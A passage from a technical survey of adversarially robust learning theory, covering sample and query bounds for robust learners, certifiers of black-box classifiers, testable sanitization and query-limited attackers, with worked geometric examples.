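Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this factor by changing how the learner counts votes. Their agnostic learner scores each input by the share of hypotheses that label it 1, and averages these scores over training sets that range in size from one third to two thirds of the sample. It then uses the last third of the sample to choose the cut-off with the lowest adversarial loss. If 45% of the hypotheses output 1 throughout U(x) and the correct label is 1, a cut-off of 0.4 classifies the example correctly where a majority vote would fail.

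The proof compares each hypothesis's errors on its own subset with its errors on the examples left out. On the subset, RERM does at least as well as the best hypothesis for the whole sample. Because the subset is random and the VC dimension is d, the errors on the examples left out exceed those on the subset by at most about √(dm) on average. Dividing by m gives an excess of √(d/m) per example, which corresponds to the 1/ε² rate.

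A refinement of the argument, which disregards small losses in the score, gives a bound that improves when the best hypothesis is good:

L(ĥ; U) ≤ opt(U) + C·(√(opt(U)·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m),

where C is a constant. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the general agnostic rate suggests 100,000 examples, again without constants or the term for δ. The refined bound suggests 25,000 if the best hypothesis has an adversarial loss of 25%, and only about 1,000 if it has a loss of 1%. The corresponding result for ordinary learning is itself from August 2026, when Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy proved it in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026). Hanneke and Shaeiri use a lemma from that paper to choose the cut-off.

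Robust learning can still be harder than ordinary learning, even though the bounds match. The bounds limit only the excess over opt(U), which may be much larger than the lowest ordinary loss in H. They also concern the worst distribution, and on a particular distribution robust learning can still need more data. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2018 example by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, in which the data come from two Gaussian clouds in p dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough for ordinary learning in this case, while robust learning needs at least on the order of √p/log p.

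### How many RERM calls are necessary

The sample size needed in the worst case over perturbation types is now known up to constants, but this doesn't settle how much computation is needed. In ordinary learning, a few calls to ERM are enough. Larsen's method needed a number of calls that grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026), Rawal and Zhivotovskiy reduced this to three: they split the sample into three equal blocks, run ERM on each and take a majority vote.

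Montasser proves that robust learning has no comparable shortcut in general. For every d and every number of training examples m, he constructs a family of classes with VC dimension d and dual VC dimension d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1. Any learner that makes fewer than d\* RERM calls fails on at least one of these classes. With probability at least 1/3, its expected adversarial loss exceeds 1/5, although some hypothesis in the class has zero loss. For d = 10, even 2,046 calls can be too few. The theorem assumes that the learner can find out which class it faces only through RERM, because a learner that knew the class and had unlimited computing time could carry out RERM itself.

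The construction uses a large number K of hypotheses, including a target with zero loss. Let B = 2^d − 1, so that d\* = 2B + 1. Each point that the attacker can use has a default label and a list of at most B hypotheses that give it the opposite label. All other hypotheses give it the default label. For each example, a random set of hypotheses is vulnerable. This set includes nearly all the hypotheses but never the target. The attacker can move an example with label y to any point whose default label is y and whose list contains only vulnerable hypotheses.

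Each list of exceptions can have at most B members, which bounds both dimensions. If 2B + 1 hypotheses are split into two groups in any way, the smaller group has at most B members and can serve as a list. Every pattern of labels on these hypotheses therefore occurs, so the dual VC dimension is at least 2B + 1. To label d + 1 points in every possible way, the class would need 2B + 2 hypotheses that split evenly at each point. Each split would require a list with B + 1 members, which is over the limit, so the VC dimension is at most d.

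For d = 1, each list has at most one exception and d\* is 3. Suppose a learner makes two calls and receives hypotheses 4 and 7. The attacker can then use these two points:

| Default label | Exception | Correct label | Hypothesis 4 | Hypothesis 7 | Any other hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Hypothesis 4 labels both points 0 and hypothesis 7 labels both 1, so no combination of the two can distinguish the points, although their correct labels differ. A third hypothesis would break the tie correctly in both rows. For larger d, any 2B hypotheses can likewise be split into two lists of B, which produce a pair of points that none of the hypotheses can distinguish. Among any 2B + 1 different hypotheses, at most B are exceptions at a given point, so the majority is correct at every point the attacker can reach.

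Montasser makes K so large that many other hypotheses also have zero loss on the m training examples, so RERM is unlikely to return the target. He also copies the points into many separate blocks and shuffles each block independently, so memorizing the correct labels of individual points rarely helps. A test example almost always comes from a block that the learner has not seen, where the learner's choice between the two points is close to a random guess.

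However, the hard classes depend on the number of training examples, m. For d = 1, K is 9 million when m = 1 and grows by a factor of 3,000 with each further example. If a learner had two more examples than the class was built for, the target would almost certainly be the only hypothesis with zero loss on the sample, and a single RERM call would find it. The theorem therefore shows that no number of examples fixed by d, ε and δ can make up for too few calls, but not that any one class needs d\* calls at every sample size.

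The attacker in these classes also has an enormous number of options. Idan Attias and colleagues showed in 2022 that if the attacker has at most k options at each input, a single RERM call is enough on realizable data, using on the order of d log k/ε examples, up to other logarithmic factors. Some tolerant learners also need only one call.

Bagging is still a large computational improvement on the 2019 learner, whose number of RERM calls grew like n^d. If RERM runs efficiently and d\* is polynomial in d, robust learning on realizable data is also efficient. The condition on d\* holds for linear classifiers and for feed-forward networks with threshold activations. The calls can also run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting has to wait for the previous one. But in practice a RERM call corresponds to a complete run of adversarial training, and the final classifier must evaluate every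 voter at each prediction. A worst-case class with d = 20 has a dual VC dimension of about 2.1 million, so the algorithm can require a very large amount of computation.

Both proofs for realizable data also require RERM to be correct on every perturbation of the examples it receives, and adversarial training achieves this only approximately. In robust overfitting, further adversarial training lowers the loss on the training data but raises it on fresh data. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained models would reduce this effect.

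### Proper learners and particular attackers

The 2019 result that some classes have no proper robust learner still holds alongside the 2026 bounds, but Hanneke and Shaeiri identify classes for which binomial bagging can produce a proper output. Their condition uses the projection number, the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses in H, some member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them dissent. For thresholds, k is 2 because the majority vote of several thresholds is the median threshold. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples on realizable data.

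For the class on which proper learners fail, k is infinite. A large collection of its hypotheses contains only one that disagrees with the rest at each exceptional point, so the projected hypothesis would need to have none of those exceptional points, and the class contains no such hypothesis.

The bounds also hold uniformly over all perturbation types, which can make them loose for a particular one. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues gave an example with linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin and an attacker who can change all but a few features arbitrarily. A finite version has 1,000 features, 10 of which the attacker cannot change. The VC dimension is 1,000, so the uniform bound grows like 1,000/ε. But any classifier that gives weight to a feature the attacker controls has adversarial loss 1 on every example. The learner can therefore discard those 990 features and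 learn a linear classifier on the other 10 from on the order of 10/ε examples.

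## Certifying a black-box classifier with a limited number of queries

The 2026 bounds give assurance to whoever runs the learner, but not to a user who buys a finished classifier. In *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026) describe a bank that orders a classifier for loan applications and wants to know whether the classifier is safe to deploy. Suppose the bank can submit any application and read the decision, but cannot see the code or the training data. Ashtiani and colleagues studied this situation in 2020 and first proposed tolerance for it, three years before they applied the idea to learning.

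### Why adversarial loss is harder to estimate than error

A certifier is an algorithm that receives a random sample of inputs and may query the classifier h at any point z, learning only the label h(z). It must estimate L(h; U) to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A class H is certifiable under U if some certifier achieves this for every h in H and every data distribution, using numbers of examples and queries that depend only on ε and δ. The certifier knows H and U. In the 2020 definition, the inputs are unlabelled, but recognizing a misclassification requires the true label, so the calculations below assume a labelled sample.

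Ordinary error is easy to estimate. The certifier queries h once at each sampled input and counts the mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, implies that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough. An estimate within 5 percentage points (ε = 0.05) with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) takes 1,060 examples and the same number of queries. This number doesn't depend on the complexity of h, because the sample has no influence on h.

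The adversarial loss is also an average of zeros and ones, so 1,060 examples would again be enough if the certifier could find the loss on each. The difficulty is determining whether x is in the margin area. A single point of U(x) with a different label from x proves that it is. But if U(x) is infinite, no finite number of agreeing labels proves that x is outside the margin area unless the certifier knows something about the shape of h, which is why the definition refers to a class.

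Random queries are a poor substitute for such knowledge. Suppose U(x) is a disc of radius 1 and the decision boundary is a straight line that cuts 0.01 into the disc. The sliver beyond the line has only 0.06% of the disc's area. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), finding a failure of probability s takes about ln(1/η)/s random queries if the chance of missing it is at most η. For 99% confidence, that is about 7,700 queries for a single input, and the number grows without limit as the sliver gets thinner.

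Some auditing methods avoid the problem by estimating a different quantity. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, measure how often a random perturbation of a random input changes the label. Their method uses queries to find the parity functions that correlate most strongly with the classifier, then computes the probability of a change from those correlations. It needs no knowledge of the class and uses on the order of 1/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. In the sliver example, a perturbation drawn uniformly from the disc changes the label with probability 0.0006, while the adversarial loss is 1.

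### Half-planes and a diamond

A half-plane classifier gives the label 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. Let U(x) be the set of points whose horizontal and vertical distances from x add up to at most 1. This is the unit ball of the ℓ1 norm centered at x, a diamond with corners one unit to the left of, to the right of, above and below x.

The certifier queries x and the four corners of the diamond. If all five labels agree, the whole diamond has that label, because a straight line with all four corners on one side has the whole diamond on that side. If a corner's label differs from x's, that corner is a successful attack. Each example therefore takes five queries, and 1,060 examples take 5,300.

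The argument needs only the region around x to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) had already used this fact to study how an attacker can evade classifiers that give one of their two labels on a convex region. When x lies inside the convex region of an n-dimensional space, the ℓ1 ball around x stays inside exactly when its 2n corners do. When x lies outside, checking the corners is not enough, because the region can enter the ball through a face and miss every corner.

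### Half-planes and a disc

Ashtiani and colleagues prove that half-planes are not certifiable when U(x) is the disc of radius 1 around x. They put all the probability on the origin, with label 1. For a classifier that labels the origin correctly, the expected adversarial loss is either 0 or 1, so any estimate with an error below 1/2 is enough to tell whether the decision boundary cuts the disc.

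The proof exchanges points and lines. The hidden boundary is the line of points (u, v) with au + bv + 1 = 0, and the proof represents it by the single point (a, b). The line's distance from the origin is 1/√(a² + b²), so the boundary cuts the disc exactly when (a, b) lies outside the circle of radius 1. A query at (u, v) returns the sign of au + bv + 1, which determines which side of a line fixed by u and v the point (a, b) lies on. The certifier therefore has to find out whether a point is inside a circle by asking only which side of various lines it is on.

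These lines cut the plane into cells, and an opponent can always answer so that the cell of points consistent with its answers contains an arc of the circle. This cell is the whole plane at first. Each new line either misses the cell or splits it in two, and at least one part contains an arc. When the certifier stops, the remaining cell therefore contains points just inside the circle and points just outside it. The opponent then chooses a point from whichever side makes the certifier's estimate wrong.

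This proof covers only deterministic certifiers, because the opponent must be able to predict the queries and the final estimate. The authors left randomized certifiers to future work.

The result seems easy to extend to randomized certifiers. Suppose the boundary has a random direction and is equally likely to lie at a distance slightly less than 1 or slightly more than 1 from the origin. A query can distinguish the two cases only if it lands in the thin strip between the two possible lines. Once its random choices are fixed, a certifier with a budget of q queries has at most 2^q − 1 points it could query, since each query depends only on earlier answers. As the strip narrows, the probability that it contains any of those points falls to zero, and the certifier is wrong almost half the time. The budget depends only on ε and δ, so the opponent can choose a strip thin enough to defeat the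 certifier. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* uses the same technique, known as Yao's minimax principle, to bound what adaptive evaluators can learn about rare failures.

### A polygon between two circles

The hard boundaries all pass at a distance of almost exactly 1 from the input. Tolerance excuses the certifier from settling those cases. A tolerant certifier knows U and a larger reference type V, and with probability at least 1 − δ its estimate must lie between

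L(h; U) − ε and L(h; V) + ε.

Let V(x) be the disc of radius 1 + γ. The certifier draws a regular polygon that contains U(x) and lies within V(x), and queries x and the polygon's corners. If all the labels agree, h is constant on the polygon and therefore on U(x). If a corner disagrees, V(x) contains a successful attack. The verdict on each example therefore lies between the loss under U and the loss under V, and the average verdict lies between the average losses. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for the ε on either side.

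A polygon with k corners on the outer circle comes closest to x at the middle of each side, where its distance from x is (1 + γ)cos(π/k). This distance must be at least 1, so k must be at least π/arccos(1/(1 + γ)). This bound is 7.3 for γ = 0.1 and 22.3 for γ = 0.01, so the certifier needs 8 and 23 corners respectively. When γ is small, the number of corners is close to π/√(2γ), so a tolerance a hundred times smaller requires about ten times as many.

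| Tolerance γ | Corners | Queries for 1,060 examples, including x itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4,240 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 9,540 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 25,440 |
| 0.001 | 71 | 76,320 |

Certification needs this few queries only in the plane. In n dimensions, the corners must together cover every direction, and for γ = 0.1 each corner covers only the directions within about 25 degrees of it. In 100 dimensions, each corner covers less than one part in 10^37 of all directions, so the polytope needs more than 10^37 corners.

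For half-spaces, a certifier can do much better by locating the boundary. Nelson and colleagues describe a 2005 method by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek that estimates a linear classifier's boundary with one line search per dimension. The estimate is not precise enough for exact certification in borderline cases, but it can be precise enough for tolerant certification when the data lie in a bounded region. For classifiers with a general convex region, however, Nelson and colleagues show that finding the nearest successful attack in Euclidean distance can take exponentially many queries in n, even if the distance found may be too large by a factor of 1 + ε.

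### When the interval is too wide

A low tolerant estimate of, say, 3% implies that L(h; U) is at most 3% + ε. A high estimate implies only that the classifier does badly against the larger attack V, and the classifier may still be perfectly robust against U.

For example, when γ = 0.1, the octagon's sides come within 1.016 of x and its corners are at distance 1.1. A boundary at distance 1.05 from x cuts off a corner in some directions and misses the octagon in others. The certifier may therefore report an attack or not, although no attack exists within distance 1 in either case.

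If every input lies 1.05 from the boundary and h classifies them all correctly, then L(h; U) = 0 and L(h; V) = 1. Any estimate from 0 to 1 is then acceptable, so a certifier that always returned 1/2 without making a query would satisfy the definition. In practice, many inputs may well lie just over 1 from the boundary, because a model trained to withstand attacks of radius 1 gains nothing from a wider margin.

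The interval is narrow when few inputs lie in the gap between the two radii. In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) use the boundary volume, the probability of the margin area when U(x) is a ball of radius r. For half-spaces, it is proportional to r under a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. For standard Gaussian inputs and a boundary through their centre, the boundary volume is 8.0% at radius 0.1 and 8.8% at radius 0.11. When ε is 5 percentage points, a tolerance of 0.1 adds less than 1 point to the uncertainty.

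The user can find out which situation applies by running the certifier again, with r as the larger radius and r/(1 + γ) as the smaller one. The second estimate minus ε is a lower bound on L(h; U), and the first estimate plus ε is an upper bound. If the two bounds are far apart even though ε is small, many inputs lie at a distance of about r from the boundary, so the result depends heavily on the exact radius.

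### A class that no amount of tolerance makes certifiable

Tolerance works for half-planes because only borderline cases were difficult. Ashtiani and colleagues also give a class whose difficulty is unrelated to borderline cases. It contains, for each point p in the plane, a classifier h_p that labels p as 1 and every other point as 0. The class has VC dimension 1 because no classifier in it labels two points as 1.

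In this example, all the probability is again on the origin, this time with label 0, and every query so far has returned 0. The certifier cannot tell whether p is an unqueried point in U(x), which would make the loss 1 under both U and V, or lies outside V(x), which would make both losses 0. An acceptable estimate must be within ε of 1 in the first case and within ε of 0 in the second, and no number satisfies both if ε is below 1/2, however large γ is. Random queries do not help, because if the opponent draws p at random from the disc, any finite list of points misses it with probability 1.

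Yet this class is easy to learn robustly. The margin area of h_p is the disc of radius 1 around p, and discs in the plane have VC dimension 3, so the margin-class condition of the same 2020 paper implies that RERM succeeds with a modest number of examples. The learner knows which hypothesis it has chosen, but the certifier has to find p by trial and error.

### Witness sets

The successful certifiers all query a fixed set of points around x whose labels determine whether x is in the margin area. Ashtiani and colleagues call this a witness set. The same set must work for every hypothesis in H, and the certifier must know in advance which patterns of labels mean that x is in the margin area. For half-planes and the diamond, x and the four corners form a witness set. If every input has a witness set of at most k points, 1,060 × k queries are enough for the accuracy used above.

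Finite witness sets are also necessary for deterministic certifiers. If all the probability is on x, the sample never varies, so the certifier's queries depend only on the answers it receives. With a budget of q queries, it can query only finitely many points across all possible sequences of answers, and the labels of those points must determine whether the classifier is robust at x. An attacker that uses a fixed list of queries and always finds an attack when one exists also provides a witness set.

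The 2020 paper gives a condition that guarantees finite witness sets. Suppose h(x) = 0. Each hypothesis assigns the label 1 to some subset of U(x), possibly empty. A nonempty subset of this kind is minimal if it contains no smaller one. If there are only finitely many minimal subsets, the certifier picks one point from each. Any hypothesis that assigns the label 1 somewhere in U(x) assigns it to every point of some minimal subset, and therefore to at least one of the chosen points. The case h(x) = 1 is the same with the labels exchanged.

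In the diamond, the minimal parts for label 1 are the four corners, taken one at a time, because for each corner some half-plane contains it and no other point of the diamond. The corners also serve for label 0, because any half-plane that meets the diamond contains at least one of them. In the disc, every point on the circumference is a minimal part, so there are infinitely many.

The proof assumes that every non-empty part contains a minimal one, which can fail even for thresholds. If the attacker can shift a number x by any amount less than 1 but not by exactly 1, thresholds just below x + 1 define smaller and smaller parts with no smallest one, and no finite set of queries detects them all.

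For intervals on a line, whether a certifier can succeed depends on how short the intervals can be. If an interval can be a single point, the class includes the single-point classifiers, and no certifier can succeed. If every interval has a length of at least 0.5 and the attacker can shift inputs by up to 1, the five points x − 1, x − 0.5, x, x + 0.5 and x + 1 form a witness set. An interval that lies partly inside U(x) contains x − 1 or x + 1, and an interval that lies entirely inside is too long to fit between two neighbouring points.

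Later work has not characterized in general what auditors can do. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) extends its auditing framework to adversarial loss under arbitrary perturbation sets. It conjectures that the finiteness of some complexity measure of H and U determines which classes an auditor can handle, but does not identify the measure.

### Checking the seller's promise

Every certificate so far assumes that h belongs to H. A user might want to test this assumption with a property tester, which accepts members of the class and rejects functions that disagree with every member on more than a fraction ε of the inputs. For half-spaces, the number of queries this takes is fairly well understood. *Testable Testing* (2026) summarizes earlier results showing that the number depends only on ε if the inputs are standard Gaussian, but grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions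 n if the distribution is arbitrary and unknown.

*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who expects Gaussian inputs but isn't sure the inputs are Gaussian. Its tester may report that the inputs do not have the expected distribution, and it needs on the order of n^(2/3) queries for n-dimensional inputs. For 1,000 dimensions, that is 100 queries instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

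However, passing the test does not guarantee that the certificate is valid. A seller could take a half-space and reverse its label at a fine grid of isolated points. Under a continuous distribution those points have probability zero, so the tester accepts. But every input now has a reversed point within the attacker's reach, and a certifier that queries only a few corners will almost never query one. The tester misses this because it measures disagreement on typical inputs, and the adversarial loss depends on the worst point near each input.

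Sellers can plant such flaws on purpose. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) cite a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who used cryptographic techniques to build classifiers with backdoors. A tiny change to the input controls the output, and the user cannot feasibly detect the backdoor.

Queries that return outcome probabilities, rather than only labels, can make up for some of the certifier's missing knowledge of the classifier. *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (2026) certifies individual inputs using observed outcome probabilities and known measurement settings, without access to the classifier's internal structure. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the certified safe radius averaged 0.0012, close to the 0.0013 of a numerical reference with full access. The certified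 upper bound on the radius was much looser, at 0.3166.

### Repairing or replacing the classifier

The bank needs to end up with a robust classifier, but it does not necessarily need to know how robust the seller's is. Zampetakis and colleagues first consider testing the size of a classifier's boundary, show that this is hard, and then turn to what they call testable sanitization. As Lange and colleagues describe it, the algorithm receives samples, query access to a classifier and a claim that the classifier's boundary volume is small. It may reject the classifier only if the claim is false. If it does not reject, it must produce a repaired version that is close to the original and has a small boundary volume.

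Sanitization requires no assumption about the class or the data distribution, but the repaired classifier is robust only at a radius about √n times smaller than the claimed one. This loss is unavoidable in this setting, up to logarithmic factors. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784 and the factor is about 28. A claim of robustness at radius 1 then yields robustness at a radius of about 0.036, which corresponds to a tolerance parameter of about 27. In the general guarantee, the permitted disagreement with the original classifier also depends on the bound on boundary volume, so a weak robustness claim allows larger changes to the predictions.

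Lange and colleagues avoid the loss of radius by assuming Gaussian inputs and replacing the classifier. The user draws fresh Gaussian inputs, labels them by querying the seller's classifier, and trains a new classifier on them. If some function close to the original classifier has boundary volume at most Kr at every radius r, then the new classifier roughly preserves the original's predictions, and its boundary volume at the chosen radius is at most a constant times Kr, even if the original was not robust.

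Their learner fits a polynomial Q(x, a), where a is an extra coordinate absent from the data. It labels x by comparing the score Q(x, 0) with a threshold. Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) serve as upper and lower bounds on the score within distance r of x. The bounds are valid if Q never changes faster along x than it increases along a, because Q then cannot rise on the way from (x, r) to (y, 0) for any y within distance r of x. The learner enforces this condition approximately and keeps the average gap between the bounds small. A randomly chosen threshold then seldom falls inside the gap, and where it falls outside, the label is constant within distance r of x.

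For small radii, the running time is n to a power of about K²/ε². With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 100 before constants and logarithmic factors, so the method is not yet practical. The replacement may also mislabel some inputs that contain a backdoor trigger. It guarantees only that, for most inputs, no change of size up to r alters the prediction.

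## Attackers with a limited query budget

The adversarial loss counts an error whenever a harmful perturbation exists, even if no attacker could find it. For example, an attacker who can only submit points and read their labels can do no better than guess the location of the point p in the single-point classifiers that defeat every certifier. Robust learning might therefore become easier, or matter less, if the loss counted only attacks that someone could find. In 2020 Ashtiani and colleagues studied this idea by limiting the attacker's queries. Other researchers have limited what the attacker knows, how long it can compute or how well it can learn.

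### What a query-based attacker must achieve

In the 2020 definition, an attacker for a class H and a perturbation type U receives a finite set S of inputs and may query a classifier h from H. It returns a set of points, each of which must be a successful attack: it lies in U(x) for some x in S, and h labels it differently from x. Attackers can have four further properties:

- A perfect attacker finds an attack on every input in S that has one, for every S and every h in H.
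- A proper attacker queries only points in the perturbation sets of the inputs in S. (This has nothing to do with proper learners.)
- An efficient attacker makes a number of queries that grows at most linearly with the size of S.
- A non-adaptive attacker fixes all its queries before it sees any answers.

For half-planes and the diamond, the certifier's five queries per input also give an attacker with all four properties. This attacker returns every corner whose label differs from the input's. For half-planes and the disc, no perfect attacker has a finite query budget. If one did, a certifier could run it on each sampled input and count the successes. That would make half-planes certifiable under the disc, which they are not.

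A perfect non-adaptive attacker always provides a witness set. When it is given the single input x, its list of queries is fixed, and the answers determine whether it returns a point. Because it is perfect, it returns a point exactly when x lies in the margin area, so the labels of the queried points determine whether x lies there. If the attacker is instead adaptive and makes at most q queries, the at most 2^q − 1 points it could query also form a witness set, though a much larger one.

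A witness set does not always yield an attacker. Suppose each single-point classifier also labeled one distant flag point 1 whenever p lay in the disc around the origin. One query at the flag point would determine whether the origin is vulnerable, but finding p would be as hard as before.

### From an efficient attacker to a small sample

The main theorem on attackers in the 2020 paper shows that a cheap attack can help the learner. It makes three assumptions about a class H of VC dimension d:

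- The data are robustly realizable.
- H and U have a perfect, proper and efficient attacker.
- H is properly compressible. This means that any n examples that some hypothesis in H labels correctly can be compressed to on the order of d log n examples, and that the classifier reconstructed from them belongs to H.

Under these assumptions, on the order of t log² t examples are enough for robust learning, where t = d/ε². The third assumption concerns ordinary compression, with no attacker. Boosting gives every class a compression scheme of the required size, but the scheme outputs a majority vote, which may lie outside H. In 2020 it was an open question whether every class of finite VC dimension is properly compressible.

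Thresholds with shifts of up to 1 illustrate the proof. An attacker who queries x − 1, x and x + 1 is perfect, proper and efficient. Let the training sample again consist of the points 1 and 3 with label 0, and the points 6 and 9 with label 1.

The learner picks a hypothesis h with zero adversarial loss on the sample, such as the threshold at 4.5. It runs the attacker against h on each input and adds every queried point to the sample with the label that h gives it. Since the attacker is efficient, this adds at most a constant number C of points per input.

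| Training example | Queried points | Labels given by h |
|---|---|---|
| 1, label 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3, label 0 | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 6, label 1 | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 9, label 1 | 8, 9, 10 | 1, 1, 1 |

The learner compresses the enlarged sample, treating all these points as ordinary data. For thresholds, it can keep the smallest point labelled 1, which is 5, and reconstruct the threshold at 5. The reconstructed classifier agrees with h on every query, so the attacker would make the same queries against it, get the same answers and return nothing, as it did against h. A perfect attacker returns nothing only when no attack exists, so the reconstructed classifier has zero adversarial loss on the training sample.

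This step requires the compression to be proper. The attacker is perfect only against members of H, so its failure against a majority vote would not show that the vote is robust.

**Replacing the query points.** The compression bound applies only to classifiers rebuilt from training examples, and the point 5 is not a training example. The attacker queried 5 while attacking the training example at 6, so the learner stores that example instead, along with about 2C extra bits. Half of these bits record the answers the attacker received, and the other half mark which of its queries are in the compressed set.

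**Decoding.** To rebuild the classifier, the decoder simulates the attack on 6. The attacker's first query is 5, and the decoder takes the answer from the stored bits instead of querying h. The bits also mark this query as the one to keep. The decoder thus recovers the point 5 with label 1 and returns the threshold at 5.

The attacker thus turns an ordinary compression scheme into a robust one. Out of m examples, the robust scheme keeps on the order of d log m, each with a constant number of extra bits, which implies the sample bound.

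For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, t is 1,000 and t log² t is about 48,000, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. The dependence on 1/ε² seems unnecessary, because the compression bound for realizable data, as used for the 2019 learner, gives on the order of d log²(d/ε)/ε examples, or about 2,100 here. At the time, either figure was a large improvement for classes whose dual VC dimension is exponential in d.

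The learned classifier has low adversarial loss under U in the usual sense, so an attacker gains nothing by exceeding the query budget in this theorem.

### Does hard learning make attacks hard to find?

Ashtiani and colleagues also infer from the theorem that if robust learning is hard, attacks must be hard to find, even where they exist. They therefore suggest that the large number of examples robust learning seemed to need may not matter against attackers with bounded query budgets.

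This argument now has few applications to improper learning, because the 2026 bounds of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri show that an improper robust learner never needs more than on the order of d/ε examples on realizable data. The argument still applies to proper learning, because some classes have no proper robust learner and the theorem's decoder always outputs a member of H.

A simpler argument appears to give a stronger result than the theorem. Suppose a perfect attacker needs at most q queries on any input. Then the labels of fewer than 2^q points determine whether an input lies in the margin area, and the labels of fewer than 2^q·n points determine which of n inputs do. A class of VC dimension d can label that many points in at most (e·2^q·n/d)^d ways. Once n is larger than some constant multiple of qd, this is less than 2^n, so the margin areas cannot pick out every subset of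 the n inputs. The margin class therefore has VC dimension at most on the order of qd, and by the margin-class condition in the same 2020 paper, RERM learns H robustly.

For half-planes and the diamond, d = 3 and five fixed points are enough to decide each input, so the same counting argument shows that the margin class has VC dimension at most 19. The argument doesn't require a compression scheme, realizable data or a proper attacker. The 2020 paper left the case of improper attackers open.

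A class with no proper robust learner therefore has no perfect attacker with a finite budget per input. The class on which every proper learner fails shows why. The part built for m = 10 has 30 centres, and each hypothesis is vulnerable at exactly 10 of them. At each centre, 10,015,005 hypotheses are vulnerable, each with a different exceptional point. A query that returns the label 1 rules out at most one of these hypotheses, so an attacker may need more than 10 million queries to confirm that a single centre is safe. This number grows without limit as m increases.

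However, the absence of a perfect attacker gives a user little reassurance. Half-planes with the disc have no perfect attacker, but RERM learns them easily and attacks on them are usually easy to find. An attacker can query the input and eight evenly spaced points on the edge of the unit disc around it. If the decision boundary passes within 0.92 of the input, at least one of the eight points lies on the far side. The nine queries can miss an attack only when the boundary is between 0.92 and 1 away from the input.

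A perfect attacker must also succeed against every hypothesis in H, but a real attacker faces a single classifier and may know a lot about it. In the class with 10 million hidden points, an attacker who knew which hypothesis the learner had returned would need no queries.

### Attackers who do not know the training sample

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, study an attacker that has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample or the learner's random choices. The attacker queries the classifier up to q times and then commits to a perturbation rule that moves every possible input by at most r. The query complexity of attacking a learning algorithm is the smallest q with which some attacker achieves at least half of the highest possible adversarial loss, with probability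 at least 99% over the training sample.

The paper's general lower bound comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can choose among at most 2^q perturbation rules. Suppose that any fixed rule does enough damage with probability at most one in a million over the classifiers that training could produce. Then the probability that at least one of the 2^q rules succeeds is at most 2^q in a million, so a 99% chance of success takes at least 20 queries. Learning algorithms are harder to attack if the shape of their decision boundary depends in many ways on the particular training sample, a property the paper calls high entropy.

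Nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, has such a boundary. The paper considers two parallel line segments of length m, one for each class, and 2m training examples. Each part of the boundary depends only on the examples near it, so queries in one place reveal almost nothing about other places, and the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to m. If a linear classifier is trained on the same data, the attacker can find its boundary with two binary searches, however large m is. But the bound for nearest neighbours applies only to attackers who want nearly all of the possible damage. An attacker satisfied with half of it might need fewer queries.

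Another of their results links security to accuracy. Suppose that, except with small probability, the learned classifier has ordinary error of at most δ and adversarial loss of at least η. Suppose also that, at every point near the data, the chance of training a classifier that errs there is at most Cδ. Then an attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. This guarantee is weak because it is logarithmic. With δ = 10^−20, η = 1/2 and C = 1, the bound is only 64 queries.

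The paper also restates an earlier defence that adds randomness to any classifier and at most doubles its ordinary error. An attacker who can move inputs by r then needs on the order of s/(r√n) queries, where s is the distance between the classes and n is the number of dimensions. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and r equal to a thousandth of s, this is about 36 queries.

If the attacker exceeds the budget, the guarantee no longer holds, and these bounds do not limit the damage. The paper cites an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a neural network to separate two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Its estimated error was about 10^−20, but its adversarial loss was about 1/2 for perturbations of length 0.18. An attacker who obtains the training sample may not need any queries, because if the learner makes no random choices, the attacker can repeat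 the training and inspect the result.

### Attackers with limited computing time

Cryptographers routinely assume that attackers cannot carry out certain computations in a reasonable time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to classifiers. The attacker receives a random labelled input, can query the classifier and can draw further samples from the data distribution. The number of queries has no fixed limit, but the attacker's total computation must be polynomial in the size of the input. The attacker wins if it changes at most b bits and the classifier gives the wrong label. The classifier may also reject an input as tampered, and the attacker then loses.

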